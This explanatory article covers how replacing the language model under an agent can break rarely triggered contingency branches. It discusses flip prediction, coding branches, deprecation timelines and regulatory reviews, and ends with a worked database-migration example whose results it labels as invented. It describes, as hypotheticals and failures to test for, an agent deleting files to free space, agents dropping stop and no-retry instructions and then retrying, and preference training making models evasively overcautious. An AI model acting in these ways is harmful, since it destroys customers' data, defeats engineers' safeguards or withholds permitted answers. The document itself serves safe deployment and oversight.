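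The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about women. They reported other differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers and less formatting. Google DeepMind blames the test model more than the agents, because training had changed so much else about the model. An ordinary upgrade also changes many things at once, so agents could miss a dangerous new behavior among many harmless ones.

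### Can a signal predict which cases will flip?

Diffing is used to find new behaviors in general. Sheng and Lu studied a narrower question, which was whether a signal available at run time can predict that the new version will get a particular input wrong when the old version got it right. They tested signals that describe one version and signals that compare the two.

| Signal | What it measures | Versions needed |
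|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the chosen option, or the average log-probability of the tokens in a written answer | One |
| Logit margin | The gap between the scores of the top two options | One |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model spreads its attention over the input | One |
| Output divergence | How much the probabilities of the options changed | Both |
| Likelihood drift | How differently the two versions rate the probability of the same written answer | Both |
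| Token divergence | How much the next-token probabilities differ along a written answer | Both |
| Representation drift | How much the internal states differ on the same text | Both |

The five main updates were Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of scores for the low-confidence signal across the five updates.

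| Benchmark | Items | Old version's confidence, among items it got right | New version's confidence, among items the old version got right | New version's confidence, among all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 448 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
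| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5,000 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

The old version's low confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro but sometimes no better than guessing on the programming tasks, so flips were not simply the cases that were hardest for that version.

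The new version's confidence was the best signal for multiple choice and usually enough for school mathematics. On harder mathematics, adding likelihood drift or token divergence helped clearly in three of the five updates. These signals helped most often on programming, but not reliably. On HumanEval, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update, but these results are based on only 17 and 10 flips. Combining the signals that compare versions rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

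Output divergence scored close to 1 on MMLU-Pro among items the old version got right. This score overstates the signal's usefulness, because any change from a correct multiple-choice answer must be to a wrong one, so the signal was largely detecting the change from right to wrong directly.

The last column of the table is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows whether the old version would have been right. Selecting questions by low confidence then turns up many that both versions get wrong, which aren't flips. An approved branch is a more favorable case, because the engineers already know that version A handled it correctly.

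All the models were open, had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used no separate reasoning stage. Most of the signals need token probabilities or internal states, and the comparisons also need both versions running. Sheng and Lu briefly tried using the signals to send risky cases back to the old model, which also requires the old model to still be available. A customer of a hosted model could run the same situation several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a rough sign of low confidence, but the study didn't test this. Even a good signal would only help the engineers decide which branches to test first.

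### Searching before the old version disappears

Comparing answers and using diffing agents are the practical options for a customer with no access to scores or internal states. Recorded answers from version A are enough for a fixed set of prompts, but an agent that writes new prompts needs access to both versions at the same time. The database company should therefore start its search before the provider retires version A, and save a broad collection of version A's runs in case it has new questions later.

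The engineers could give both versions the same database moves on test servers and compare the commands each version runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Ordinary chatbot prompts would reveal little about how the versions handle these moves. The engineers could also let a diffing agent alter the servers, for example by filling a disk or removing a permission. This would go well beyond the published experiments, which compared answers to prompts and didn't follow agents through long tasks with tools.

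The engineers should confirm any difference with new runs, since the agent may have noticed a coincidence or misidentified the trigger. They then need to work out whether the new behavior could interfere with a branch. If version B deletes files on a full disk, they can fill the old server's disk, let the move run for a few hours, and then slow the copy.

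## Can a branch be made less dependent on the model?

If version B mishandles a long delay, the engineers can reword the branch and test it again, but they will face the same problem with version C. They could instead handle most of the branch outside the model, or keep version A for as long as they can. Model developers could also help by training new models to preserve old behavior.

### Moving the branch into code

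In most agents, the model decides at every turn what to do next, and the surrounding program carries out its choices. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that this gives the model work that ordinary programs do better. Loops and branches have to run exactly as specified, while steps such as summarizing a text need judgment. Because a model samples its output, it may skip or repeat a required step, and this becomes more likely as the task gets longer. A better model makes these errors less often, but only code can guarantee that a loop runs the required number of times.

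Qi and colleagues therefore recommend that the program control the order of the steps and call the model only where the task needs judgment. The model can still select which of several stages comes next, but the program sets the options and acts on the answer.

Most of the database branch is exact enough to write this way:

```
every minute during the move:
    delay = read_delay_in_seconds()
    if delay is missing or out of date:
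        pause_move()
        verdict = ask_model(evidence, allowed = [healthy, behind, unclear])
        if verdict is healthy: resume_move()
        else: run_branch()
    else if delay > 300:
        run_branch()

run_branch:
    stop_move()
    lock_copying()        # only an engineer can unlock it
    switch_back_to_old_server()
    page_engineer("Move stopped. Customers are back on the old server.")
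    send_report(ask_model(log))
```

The lock prevents retries, so the model no longer needs an instruction against them. The page to the engineer has fixed wording and goes out before the model writes anything, so a failed model call can't delay it.

| Step | What the code does | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reads the delay every minute | Nothing |
| Judging | Compares the reading with 300 seconds | Interpreting missing or outdated readings |
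| Choosing | Starts the branch | Nothing |
| Completing | Stops, locks, switches back and pages | Writing the report |

This also makes testing easier. Qi and colleagues point out that a test can supply a fixed model reply and check what the program does with it. The engineers could supply "behind" and confirm that the program switches back. Such a test doesn't run the model, so its result still holds when version B replaces version A, as long as the code and tools stay the same.

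The best evidence that this design works comes from an agent that operates a desktop computer. Qi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three groups of tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. It completed 93.5% of the browser tasks, 80.0% of the tasks involving several applications, and all of the operating system tasks. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the same model without their program scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%, even though it could take 100 steps and their agent only 15. The overall scores are harder to compare because no single weighting of the three groups produces both their agent's total and its rivals' totals. Their agent may have had other advantages besides the loop in code, and they didn't test what happens when the model changes.

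*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) offers a more indirect reason to expect less drift. Its predictor was right about the next action 82% of the time for Agentless, a coding agent whose steps follow a fixed program, but only 50% of the time for an open-ended agent driven by Claude 3.5. If the program determines most of an agent's actions, a new model can change fewer of them.

### Fixed formats and validators

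A team that doesn't want to rewrite a whole branch can at least restrict the form of the model's answers. In the code above, the model has to reply "healthy", "behind" or "unclear", so the program never has to interpret a paragraph. This helps with format failures like those that Xu and Wu found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Qi and colleagues note that such a restriction guarantees the form of a decision but not its correctness. Version B could return a well-formed "healthy" when the copy is ten minutes behind.

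A validator, like the ones Vyas and colleagues proposed for process plants, can catch some wrong content, such as a switch-back command with the wrong database name. But it only checks actions that the model proposes. If version B never checks the delay, it proposes no action for the validator to reject. For this branch, the one-minute timer is probably more useful than either safeguard.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

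Code handles only the conditions that someone foresaw and specified exactly. Suppose an update makes the monitor report minutes instead of seconds. A ten-minute delay now reads as 10, well below 300, so the program carries on. A model looking at the dashboard might detect the new unit, but the code will make the same mistake every time.

In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew on 55 studies to list 36 kinds of exception in agents' work, from ambiguous goals and outdated memories to unavailable tools. They argue that ordinary error-handling code can't trace a failed action back to the faulty reasoning that led to it. Their system classifies each exception and picks a predefined response from a registry. They demonstrated it in a single case study, so its reliability is uncertain. If a model does the classifying, a team would have to retest that step after upgrading the model.

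Qi and colleagues concede that exploratory work with no known structure may suit a self-directed agent. A contingency branch has a known structure because people wrote it in advance. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely only on a coded trigger, which may miss an unforeseen kind of delay, but a weak reason to avoid a coded response. The engineers could let the model start the branch on its own evidence, as long as it can't cancel one the code has started. A new model might then cause some needless switch-backs, which people would notice, but it couldn't stop the branch from running when the reading passes 300.

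Code also reduces how much the engineers have to retest. Suppose the readings are clear in 95% of long delays, and the model has to interpret the evidence in the other 5%. If the code always handles the clear cases correctly, version B can fail in 20% of the unclear ones and the branch will still fail in only 1% of long delays (0.05 × 0.2). At 95% confidence, ruling out a 20% failure rate in the unclear cases takes 14 tests without a failure, compared with 299 to rule out 1% for the whole branch. The reduction depends on the engineers' estimate of how often the evidence is unclear. If the true share is 20%, version B can fail in only 5% of those cases to keep the branch at 1%, and the number of tests rises to 59.

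The part that still depends on the model does need retesting. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which a model picks a region of a screenshot, code enlarges it, and the model then decides where to click. They moved five of these programs from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5. The programs raised the new models' accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points on one benchmark, but on another they made no difference or lowered it by up to 10.4 points. Changing the model shifted these effects by as much as 6.9 points in the final test, but no program clearly went from helpful to harmful or the reverse.

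Zhang and colleagues also tried a shorter form of retesting, in which the new model reads the enlarged images that the old model had chosen. This takes one request per task, while a full run takes two to four. For deciding which programs to keep, it did at least as well as methods that used a fixed share of fresh runs for each program. But no program's effect reversed, so they couldn't tell whether the shorter test would detect a reversal. The test underestimated the programs mainly on tasks where the old model's enlarged views had all missed the target.

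The database branch should avoid that last problem, because the program, not the model, gathers the evidence. If the engineers save everything the program sends with each request for a verdict, they can later give version B the same input version A received.

### Records that can be rerun

To write a branch as code, the engineers must settle questions that the written plan left open, such as whether one reading above five minutes is enough to trigger the branch. Mitsui, who found that models interpret the scope of a rule differently, proposed a way to record such decisions so that a computer can check them later.

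For each open question, a model writes two throwaway programs that answer it differently and looks for an input on which their results differ. A person then chooses between the two results. Mitsui calls the question, the input and the chosen result a "decision pin". For a program that computes the volume of a sphere, a person can decide how to treat negative numbers by comparing the results for a radius of −2, where one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not help, because both programs return the same volume.

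For the database branch, a useful input would be successive readings of 4 minutes, 5 minutes 10 seconds, and 4 minutes 50 seconds. The recorded result might be "stop at the second reading". The company's original 300 tests used large delays, so they couldn't have settled this question.

Mitsui obtained pins that captured the intended decision for 34 of 40 programming tasks with one model and 36 with another. The pins agreed with the benchmark's own classification in 96% to 97% of cases when used to check 703 newly written programs. One pin wrongly rejected ten correct programs because its expected result came from a throwaway program with an unrelated bug, so people should check the whole recorded result, not only the part that answers their question.

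The same record can go into the prompt as an instruction. Models followed the pins on the recorded inputs in all 210 attempts. A written rule that stated its scope worked as well as a pin on the tasks where Mitsui compared the two, so the main advantage of a pin is that a team can run it.

Running a pin also exposed the conflict between the rules about number types and invalid input, which models had missed when they read the rules. Mitsui had hoped to measure the value of rerunning every pin after each change, but found too few conflicts to do so. His pins check finished programs, which usually give the same output every time. To check a model's judgment, the engineers would have to run each record several times.

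*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar routine for whole applications. A fixed set of tests runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates or search ranking changes, and checks for broken constraints rather than changed wording. *AgentDevel* (2026) builds a comparable check into an agent's release process and bases the release decision largely on which examples go from passing to failing.

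### How long can a version be kept?

The other strategy is to keep using version A by naming its fixed identifier, which works until the provider retires that version. The table shows some recent and upcoming retirements from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's corresponding page. Each model's life in the table starts from the date in its identifier, which is usually close to its release.

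| Model version | Date in the identifier | End of access | Approximate life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
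| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (latest version) | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 26 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It nevertheless gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two months is enough time to force a few hundred triggers if the tests are ready, but probably not if engineers have to build the tests first.

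These lifetimes are short compared with the time between long delays. If the company adopts a version on its first day and keeps it for 14 months, it will do about 1,170 database moves. There is a 31% chance that none of them will include a long delay, so the provider could retire version A before the branch has ever run in live work.

Fixing the model version also doesn't keep every setting available. Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. Requests to that version that include the setting now fail for every model. A team that relied on the setting for an older model has to stay on an older interface or give it up.

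Models sometimes remain available after their official retirement date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, and OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. Anthropic has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but the database company can't rely on that happening.

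A model with openly published weights is not subject to these dates. The company could download version A, run it for as long as it liked, and use the test methods that need token probabilities or internal states, but it would have to maintain the servers and find any serving faults itself. If its current agent uses a closed model, moving to an open one is a change of executor, so the branch would need a full round of tests.

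### Using the old version for selected cases

While both versions are available, the company could use version B for everyday work and send only risky cases to version A. Sheng and Lu tried this with open models. For three updates, they ranked the inputs by risk, using the signals they had studied as predictors of negative flips, and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model.

| Update and task | Flips repaired, using a signal that compares versions | Flips repaired, using the new version's low confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal (points) |
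|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

Sending a random 10% of inputs back to the old model would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the comparison signal helped find them. But the old model also fails some inputs that the new one gets right. In the Gemma test, the fallback repaired 5 of 17 flips and lost about 2 correct answers. For Llama, the gains and losses canceled out. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

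The database company has an easier version of this problem. It doesn't need a signal to predict which cases are risky, because the coded trigger already identifies long delays. Version A passed all 300 of its tests, so sending long delays to it should lose few correct responses. But code that recognizes the trigger can also carry out most of the branch, which would leave version A useful mainly for interpreting unclear evidence.

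Handing over in the middle of a run has its own risk. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a model that inherits another model's session history can shift toward that model's behavior. In shopping and travel-planning tasks, Qwen3.5-27B did less checking after it inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Version A may therefore not behave as it did in its own tests if it takes over from version B after nine hours. The engineers could reduce this risk by giving version A only the monitor's readings and the text of the branch, or they could include handovers in their tests.

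A fallback can also go to a person. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the alternative to the model's answer is no answer, so the method doesn't need an old model. The database program could likewise stop and page the engineer whenever the verdict is "unclear". This would still work after version A is retired, but the engineer would have to respond even at night.

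### Training a new model to keep old behavior

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, takes this approach. At the time, many teams adapted an open model to each task with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the underlying model was updated, they had to train a new adapter, and some answers that had been right became wrong.

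*MUSCLE* starts from the new adapter and trains it further on the same task, using both the old and the new model as teachers. At each token, the method checks whether the model in training predicts the correct one. If it does, the training pulls its probabilities toward the new model's. If it doesn't, the training pulls them toward the old model's:

loss = average over tokens of [m × KL(old, trained) + (1 − m) × KL(new, trained)]

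Here KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and m is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The old model therefore acts as the teacher only where the model in training predicts wrongly, and it is not needed once training ends.

| Update and task | Flips after an ordinary update (share of all items) | Flips with *MUSCLE* | Accuracy after an ordinary update | Accuracy with *MUSCLE* |
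|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, completing descriptions | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, completing descriptions | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

The 40% figure comes from the Llama result. Some of that reduction probably comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.4% of the problems, so it was a poor teacher. *MUSCLE* also doesn't cover updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, and it may pass on the old model's biases.

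In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. This training can make a model too cautious. When asked "What are the toughest questions in the world?", a model listed examples before the training but avoided a direct answer afterward.

FlipGuard adds a penalty only where training seems to have made an answer worse. With one common training method, it compares a reward model's scores for the answers from before and after training. With another, which learns directly from pairs of good and bad answers, it checks whether the good answer has become less probable. In either case, the penalty raises the probability of the better answer.

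Zhu and colleagues tested FlipGuard on a Mistral model with about 7 billion weights, using four datasets and both training methods. They counted a flip whenever a judge preferred the answer from before training. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FlipGuard reduced the flip rate in all eight combinations, by 2.4 to 25.6 percentage points. The largest reduction was from 53.6% to 28.0%.

Academic work on the problem continues. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), for example, deals with image classifiers that must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. But no developer of a leading language model appears to have reported training a release this way. Anthropic and OpenAI instead advise customers to test the replacement before they switch. Customers of closed models can't easily apply these methods themselves, since that requires access to training and to detailed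 probabilities. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

If a developer adopted such a method, it would mainly protect behavior that appears in the developer's own training examples. Those might include many cases of stopping when told to stop, which would help the database company somewhat. But they probably wouldn't include a copy that falls five minutes behind at three in the morning, with 2% of the customers left to move.

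## When should a new model reopen an approval, and what should the review contain?

Customers who test a replacement model before switching still have to decide what to do with the approvals they gave for the old model. They could cancel every approval until the agent passes its tests again, test only in proportion to the harm a failure could do, or accept any change that stays within limits agreed beforehand.

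### Suspending every affected agent

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the strictest rule, for banks and other financial institutions. Banks already keep an inventory of their statistical models, such as credit scorecards, and validate each one. But a provider can replace the language model an agent runs on without the bank changing anything, so the bank's usual change controls may miss the replacement.

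Under the proposal, software regularly checks which version the provider is running. If the version has changed, the bank suspends the agent at once. It also discards the baseline it used to monitor the agent's written reasoning, since that baseline describes the old model. The agent resumes only after it passes a full set of tests.

How strictly this applies depends on a score:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

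Impact ranges from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools term goes up to 20 and gives the most weight to tools that take irreversible actions. The top tier starts at a score of 28.5 and the second at 15.2. If the database company gave its agent 8 for impact, 4 for autonomy and 8 for tools, the agent would score 22.4, which is in the second tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow no waiver in the top two tiers.

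The rule is simple, and nobody has to guess which model changes matter, but it can be disruptive. At 1,000 moves a year, a two-week review would delay about 40, and suspending the agent mid-move could leave customers divided between two servers. The company can avoid most of this disruption by pinning version A and continuing to use it while the engineers test version B. It then needs to suspend the agent only if version A disappears or changes without notice.

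A suspension guarantees a review, but the review may still miss the branch. In the second tier, the new baseline needs at least 200 samples of the agent's reasoning, which Narayanan and Nagaraj want to include edge cases. But the monitor then compares averages, and a change that affects 1 run in 1,000 would hardly move an average. Their evidence is a simulation of 17 agents with artificial data and no language model. It shows that the bookkeeping works (for example, one failed agent blocks exactly the six agents that depend on it), but not whether the tests would catch a real change in behavior.

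### Testing where a failure would do harm

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that each customer write down what the model must do, group the tests by type of risk, and hold back an update if any group falls below its threshold, even if the overall score is good. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and commit no security violations.

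A manual test of seven Claude models used 25 prompts, with three to five runs of each. The models' code for database queries and logins stayed fairly stable, but their structured output changed more. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and both Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed exception types.

An exception type is the label a program gives an error, and other code uses it to decide how to recover. If the recovery code handles only a "timeout" and the new program reports a "connection error" instead, the recovery never starts, even though the program detected the fault correctly. The recovery code is a contingency branch in ordinary software, and a new model could break it while writing code that works correctly when no error occurs.

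The trial is too small to show how often such changes happen. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of a silent change at the provider, but it might also have been chance, since they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They say they chose their thresholds by intuition. Requiring 100% compliance is also a weak test with only five runs.

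Badagi and colleagues also want the amount of testing to match the risk, but they would block any new model until every prompt had been tested again. This seems a sensible compromise because every branch gets some testing and the dangerous ones get much more. But someone has to rank the branches by harm, and a branch that looks harmless will get only a brief check.

In *RADE*, a proposal for judging whole AI systems by their costs and risks, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that some harms shouldn't be traded off against benefits. They set a maximum probability for each severe failure, which no benefit can justify exceeding. Under this rule, the database company couldn't excuse more missed delays because version B finishes moves faster. The researchers also argue that the operator shouldn't set these limits alone, because looser limits make its system look better. The proposal is conceptual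 and includes no experiments, but both points apply directly to an approval.

### Agreeing on the change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third approach for medical devices that contain AI. When a manufacturer changes a device, it may need to submit it to the agency again, which would be slow for software that improves every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

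The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA asks for "specific, planned" changes and a protocol that covers data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. The recommendations aren't binding. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the FDA also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

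This suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model and knows what it intends to change. A customer of a hosted model can't describe the next version in advance, because the provider decides what changes. The customer can still agree on the test in advance, for example by approving any later version that fails in less than 1% of long delays. This sets the standard before anyone has a reason to loosen it, but the customer still has to run the test on each new version.

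US device law also has a test, called substantial equivalence, for comparing a new device with an older one. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the old one and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The last condition would be useful in a review of version B, because a model that handles every long delay correctly but has started deleting files raises a new question, even if it scores as well as version A on the old questions.

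### When is a modification substantial?

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains how the Act treats later changes. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

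CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, significantly affecting accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the legal provider of the modified system, so a company that changes the model inside a high-risk product could take on its vendor's duties.

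Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, since a change covered by the description needs no new assessment. But a change can stay within agreed limits and still do harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set alarms on the ward, with looser thresholds for patients rated low. An update to the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients and falls within its agreed plan. It also changes what a low rating means, so the unchanged alarm system may miss patients it would have caught before.

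When an assessment has to be repeated, EU product guidance lets the provider skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect. The database company could skip tests of the switch-back command and the paging service, but not of the model's decisions, because nobody can say in advance which of those a new model will change.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

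Most of these rules would never apply to an ordinary database move. Where they do apply, someone still has to find out that the model has changed.

| Rule | Where it applies | Would a change of hosted model come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Medical devices with AI | Only if the manufacturer tracks the model; the plan covers the change only if it describes it |
| EU substantial modification | High-risk AI systems | Only if the provider or customer knows of the change and assesses its effect |
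| *Recursive Governance* | Proposed for financial institutions | Yes, if the provider reports a new version; probably not for a serving fault under the same name |
| *Test Before You Deploy* | Any customer that adopts it | Only if the change affects behavior that the customer regularly tests |

### Can a good record carry over?

An agent's years of good performance may not justify skipping the review when its model changes. Safety engineers call an argument from past performance "proven in use." *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, accepts such a record only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. By that standard, version A's 300 passes are not evidence for version B. They might not even count fully for version A, since live delays won't all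 resemble the ones in its tests.

Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that this is too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, if slightly less so. They look for cases where engineers can justify believing that the new system is no worse than the old one. One of the strongest is an unchanged system with an added safety monitor that can only trigger the safe action, because the combined system fails to act only when the old one would have failed too. Adding a coded trigger to version A would fit this description, but replacing version A with version B would not.

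Even a well-founded belief has to be used with care, as Salako and colleagues' example of a self-driving car shows. The maker wants to be 95% confident that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in a new city. It is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city, and 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. The car needs to drive about 76 million miles without a fatality in the new city if only the evidence from that city is counted. If it has also driven 460 million miles without a fatality in the old city, their formula lowers the figure to about 17 million. But if it has driven 10 billion miles without a fatality in the old city, the figure rises to about 112 million.

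The reversal comes from the 5% doubt about the new city. A very long clean record makes it likely that the car is almost perfect in the old city, but it is no evidence against the possibility that the car is almost perfect there and not quite safe enough in the new one. A cautious assessor has to give that possibility more and more weight as the record grows. Likewise, a flawless history with version A could never establish how version B behaves.

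### Setting up the review

The database company can combine the three approaches by keeping version A in use, blocking version B until the review is finished, testing the most harmful branches most thoroughly, and setting the limits before the first run. The details and results that follow are invented.

The engineers first list every branch in the plan, what happens if that branch fails, and which of the four steps (noticing, judging, choosing and completing) depend on the model.

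| Trigger and response | Harm if the branch fails | Steps that depend on the model | Highest acceptable failure rate | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy over 5 minutes behind: stop, switch back, page the engineer, don't retry | Customers act on out-of-date records | All four | 1% | At most 1 failure in 473 runs |
| A script finds missing records after a stage: copy the stage again | Some records are missing for a few hours | Choosing, completing | 5% | No failures in 59 runs |
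| A monitor reports that the old server's disk is nearly full: stop and ask | The move halts partway | Choosing, completing | 5% | No failures in 59 runs |
| Engineer doesn't answer within 10 minutes: page a second one | Nobody responds to the problem | None; the paging service does it | Not needed | Existing test of the service still holds |

The third branch originally had a much worse possible outcome, because an agent that deleted files to free up space could destroy customers' records. The engineers removed the agent's permission to delete anything on the old server. This protects the records whichever model version is running, so the engineers could accept a looser limit.

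The 1% limit on the first branch needs a reason because it makes the review several times as expensive as a 5% limit would. A branch at the 1% limit would fail about once a century, compared with about once every 20 years at 5%. The engineers would have accepted 5%, but the head of customer support, who doesn't work on the moves, argued for 1% because the customers would bear the harm and had no way to anticipate it.

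For the forced triggers, the engineers restore 473 recorded moves on test servers and create a different delay in each. They run both versions once on each delay. They rerun version A because its old results cover only one kind of delay. The new runs also help reveal faults in the test, since a delay that both versions fail to handle may be one that no agent could have handled.

They add 100 near misses, in which the copy stays just under five minutes behind, and allow version B at most four needless stops. Meeting that limit would support the claim that version B stops needlessly in no more than 10% of such cases.

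They also decide in advance what would justify a partial approval. The failures must share a condition that ordinary software can recognize before a move begins, and version B must then complete 299 new runs where that condition is absent, with no failures. Otherwise, they will reject it.

### The results, and a restriction

| Invented test results | Runs of each version | Version A failures | Version B failures |
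|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay, in a move shorter than 8 hours | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Long delay, in a move of 8 hours or more | 153 | 1 | 9 |
| Near miss (needless stops) | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Missing records | 59 (version B only) | | 0 |
| Disk nearly full | 59 (version B only) | | 0 |

Version B passes everything except the test that matters most. It fails in 9 of the 473 long delays, and the limit allowed one.

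The two versions never failed on the same delay, so they differed on ten delays in all, or 2.1%. Abbas and colleagues suggest tracking the share of cases where a new version chooses a different kind of outcome, so that reviewers know which runs to read. This share doesn't capture changes within an outcome, such as a message to the engineer that was clear and is now vague. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new model is the likely cause.

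The engineers read the ten runs. In seven of version B's failures, the agent had condensed its notes around the eighth hour and left out the instruction to keep checking the delay, so it never checked again. In the other two, it switched back correctly, but its new notes omitted the ban on retrying, and it restarted the copy an hour later. Both problems, one of noticing and one of completing, come from omissions in the notes.

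Version B would have met a looser limit of 5%, because nine failures in 473 runs support an upper bound of about 3.3%. But in the long moves alone, it failed 5.9% of the time, and the upper bound is about 10%. Abbas and colleagues want each limit to hold separately for every group of people that a failure could affect. The customers in long moves are such a group, and they tend to have the most data.

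The failures all came in longer moves, which software can recognize because the engineers plan the length of each move. They propose to use version B only for moves planned to take six hours or less, with a program that halts any move still running after seven hours and calls an engineer. The 320 runs without failures in shorter moves aren't enough to approve this, because the engineers chose the six-hour limit after seeing which runs failed. With enough ways of dividing up the results, they could almost always have found a group without failures. They therefore run 299 new delays in moves of six hours or less. Version B handles all of them, and the company approves it for those moves only.

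Longer moves stay with version A until the provider retires it. After that, the engineers will have to split them into shorter ones or supervise them.

If the nine failures had been scattered across moves of every length, the company would have had to reject version B. Its failure rate would have been the same, but the company could not have kept it away from the dangerous cases.

The obvious repair is to have the software put the full text of the branch back into the agent's notes each time it condenses them. Badagi and colleagues advise testing a new model with the existing prompt first, because a team that changes both together can't tell which change caused a new result. The engineers, who were tempted to include the repair from the start, can now test it separately on long moves, with a new count that starts from zero. If version B passes, they can lift the restriction.

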